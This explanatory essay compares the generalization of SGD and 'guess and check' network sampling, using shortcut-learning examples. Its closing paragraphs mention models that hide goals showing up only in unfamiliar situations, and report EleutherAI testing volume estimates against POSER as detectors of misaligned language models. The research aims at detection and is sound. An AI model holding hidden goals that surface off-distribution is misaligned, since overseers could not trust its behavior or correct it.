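In all these arguments, good generalization means high accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. Networks that follow different rules can meet that standard. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training set, the moons are smaller and the two shapes appear in different places. A network can therefore classify them by shape, number of white pixels or location, and all three rules also work on test pictures from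 the same source. A standard fully connected network learned to use location.

Suppose networks that use location fill 80% of the fitting volume and networks that use shape fill the other 20%. Guess and check scores 100% on the ordinary test, and so does SGD, whichever rule it tends to find. If the shapes then appear in random places, networks that use location fall to 50% and those that use shape stay at 100%. Guess and check now averages 60%, while SGD could score anything from 50% to 100%. The methods would look equivalent on the ordinary test even if SGD had a strong bias toward one rule, which the second test could reveal.

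No guess-and-check study appears to have run the second kind of test on image classifiers. Peleg and Hein used ordinary test images of the same classes, and *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* drew its inputs from a single uniform distribution. Chiang and colleagues asked whether volume makes classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples, but left the question for future work. Matrix sensing comes closest, because its test measurements are orthogonal to the training ones. This tests whether a learner extends a pattern to new kinds of input, but the hidden matrix supplies one correct answer, and no shortcut works in training and fails later.

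The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, since guess and check is fast enough with 16 training images. One could put a small mark on every training image of a 7, collect networks that fit the training images, some found by SGD and others by guess and check, and then test them with the mark on the 0s instead. The results would show whether the networks SGD finds rely on the mark more or less than a typical network that fits the same images.

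The same limit applies to the goals and habits that training selects. Two models could do equally well on held-out examples and still have different goals or habits that show up only in unfamiliar situations. Matching SGD's performance on ordinary test data is therefore no evidence that guess and check would produce the same goals or habits.

Volume might help to tell such models apart, and Scherlis and Belrose hope their estimates will eventually help detect hidden behavior. EleutherAI, the research group where they developed the method, tried it as a detector of misaligned language models and compared the results with those of POSER, an earlier method that disturbs a model's internal signals instead of its weights. The two methods gave very different results, which surprised the researchers. The disagreement remained after they changed how they measured the models' behavior and disturbed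 only the layer that POSER had used.
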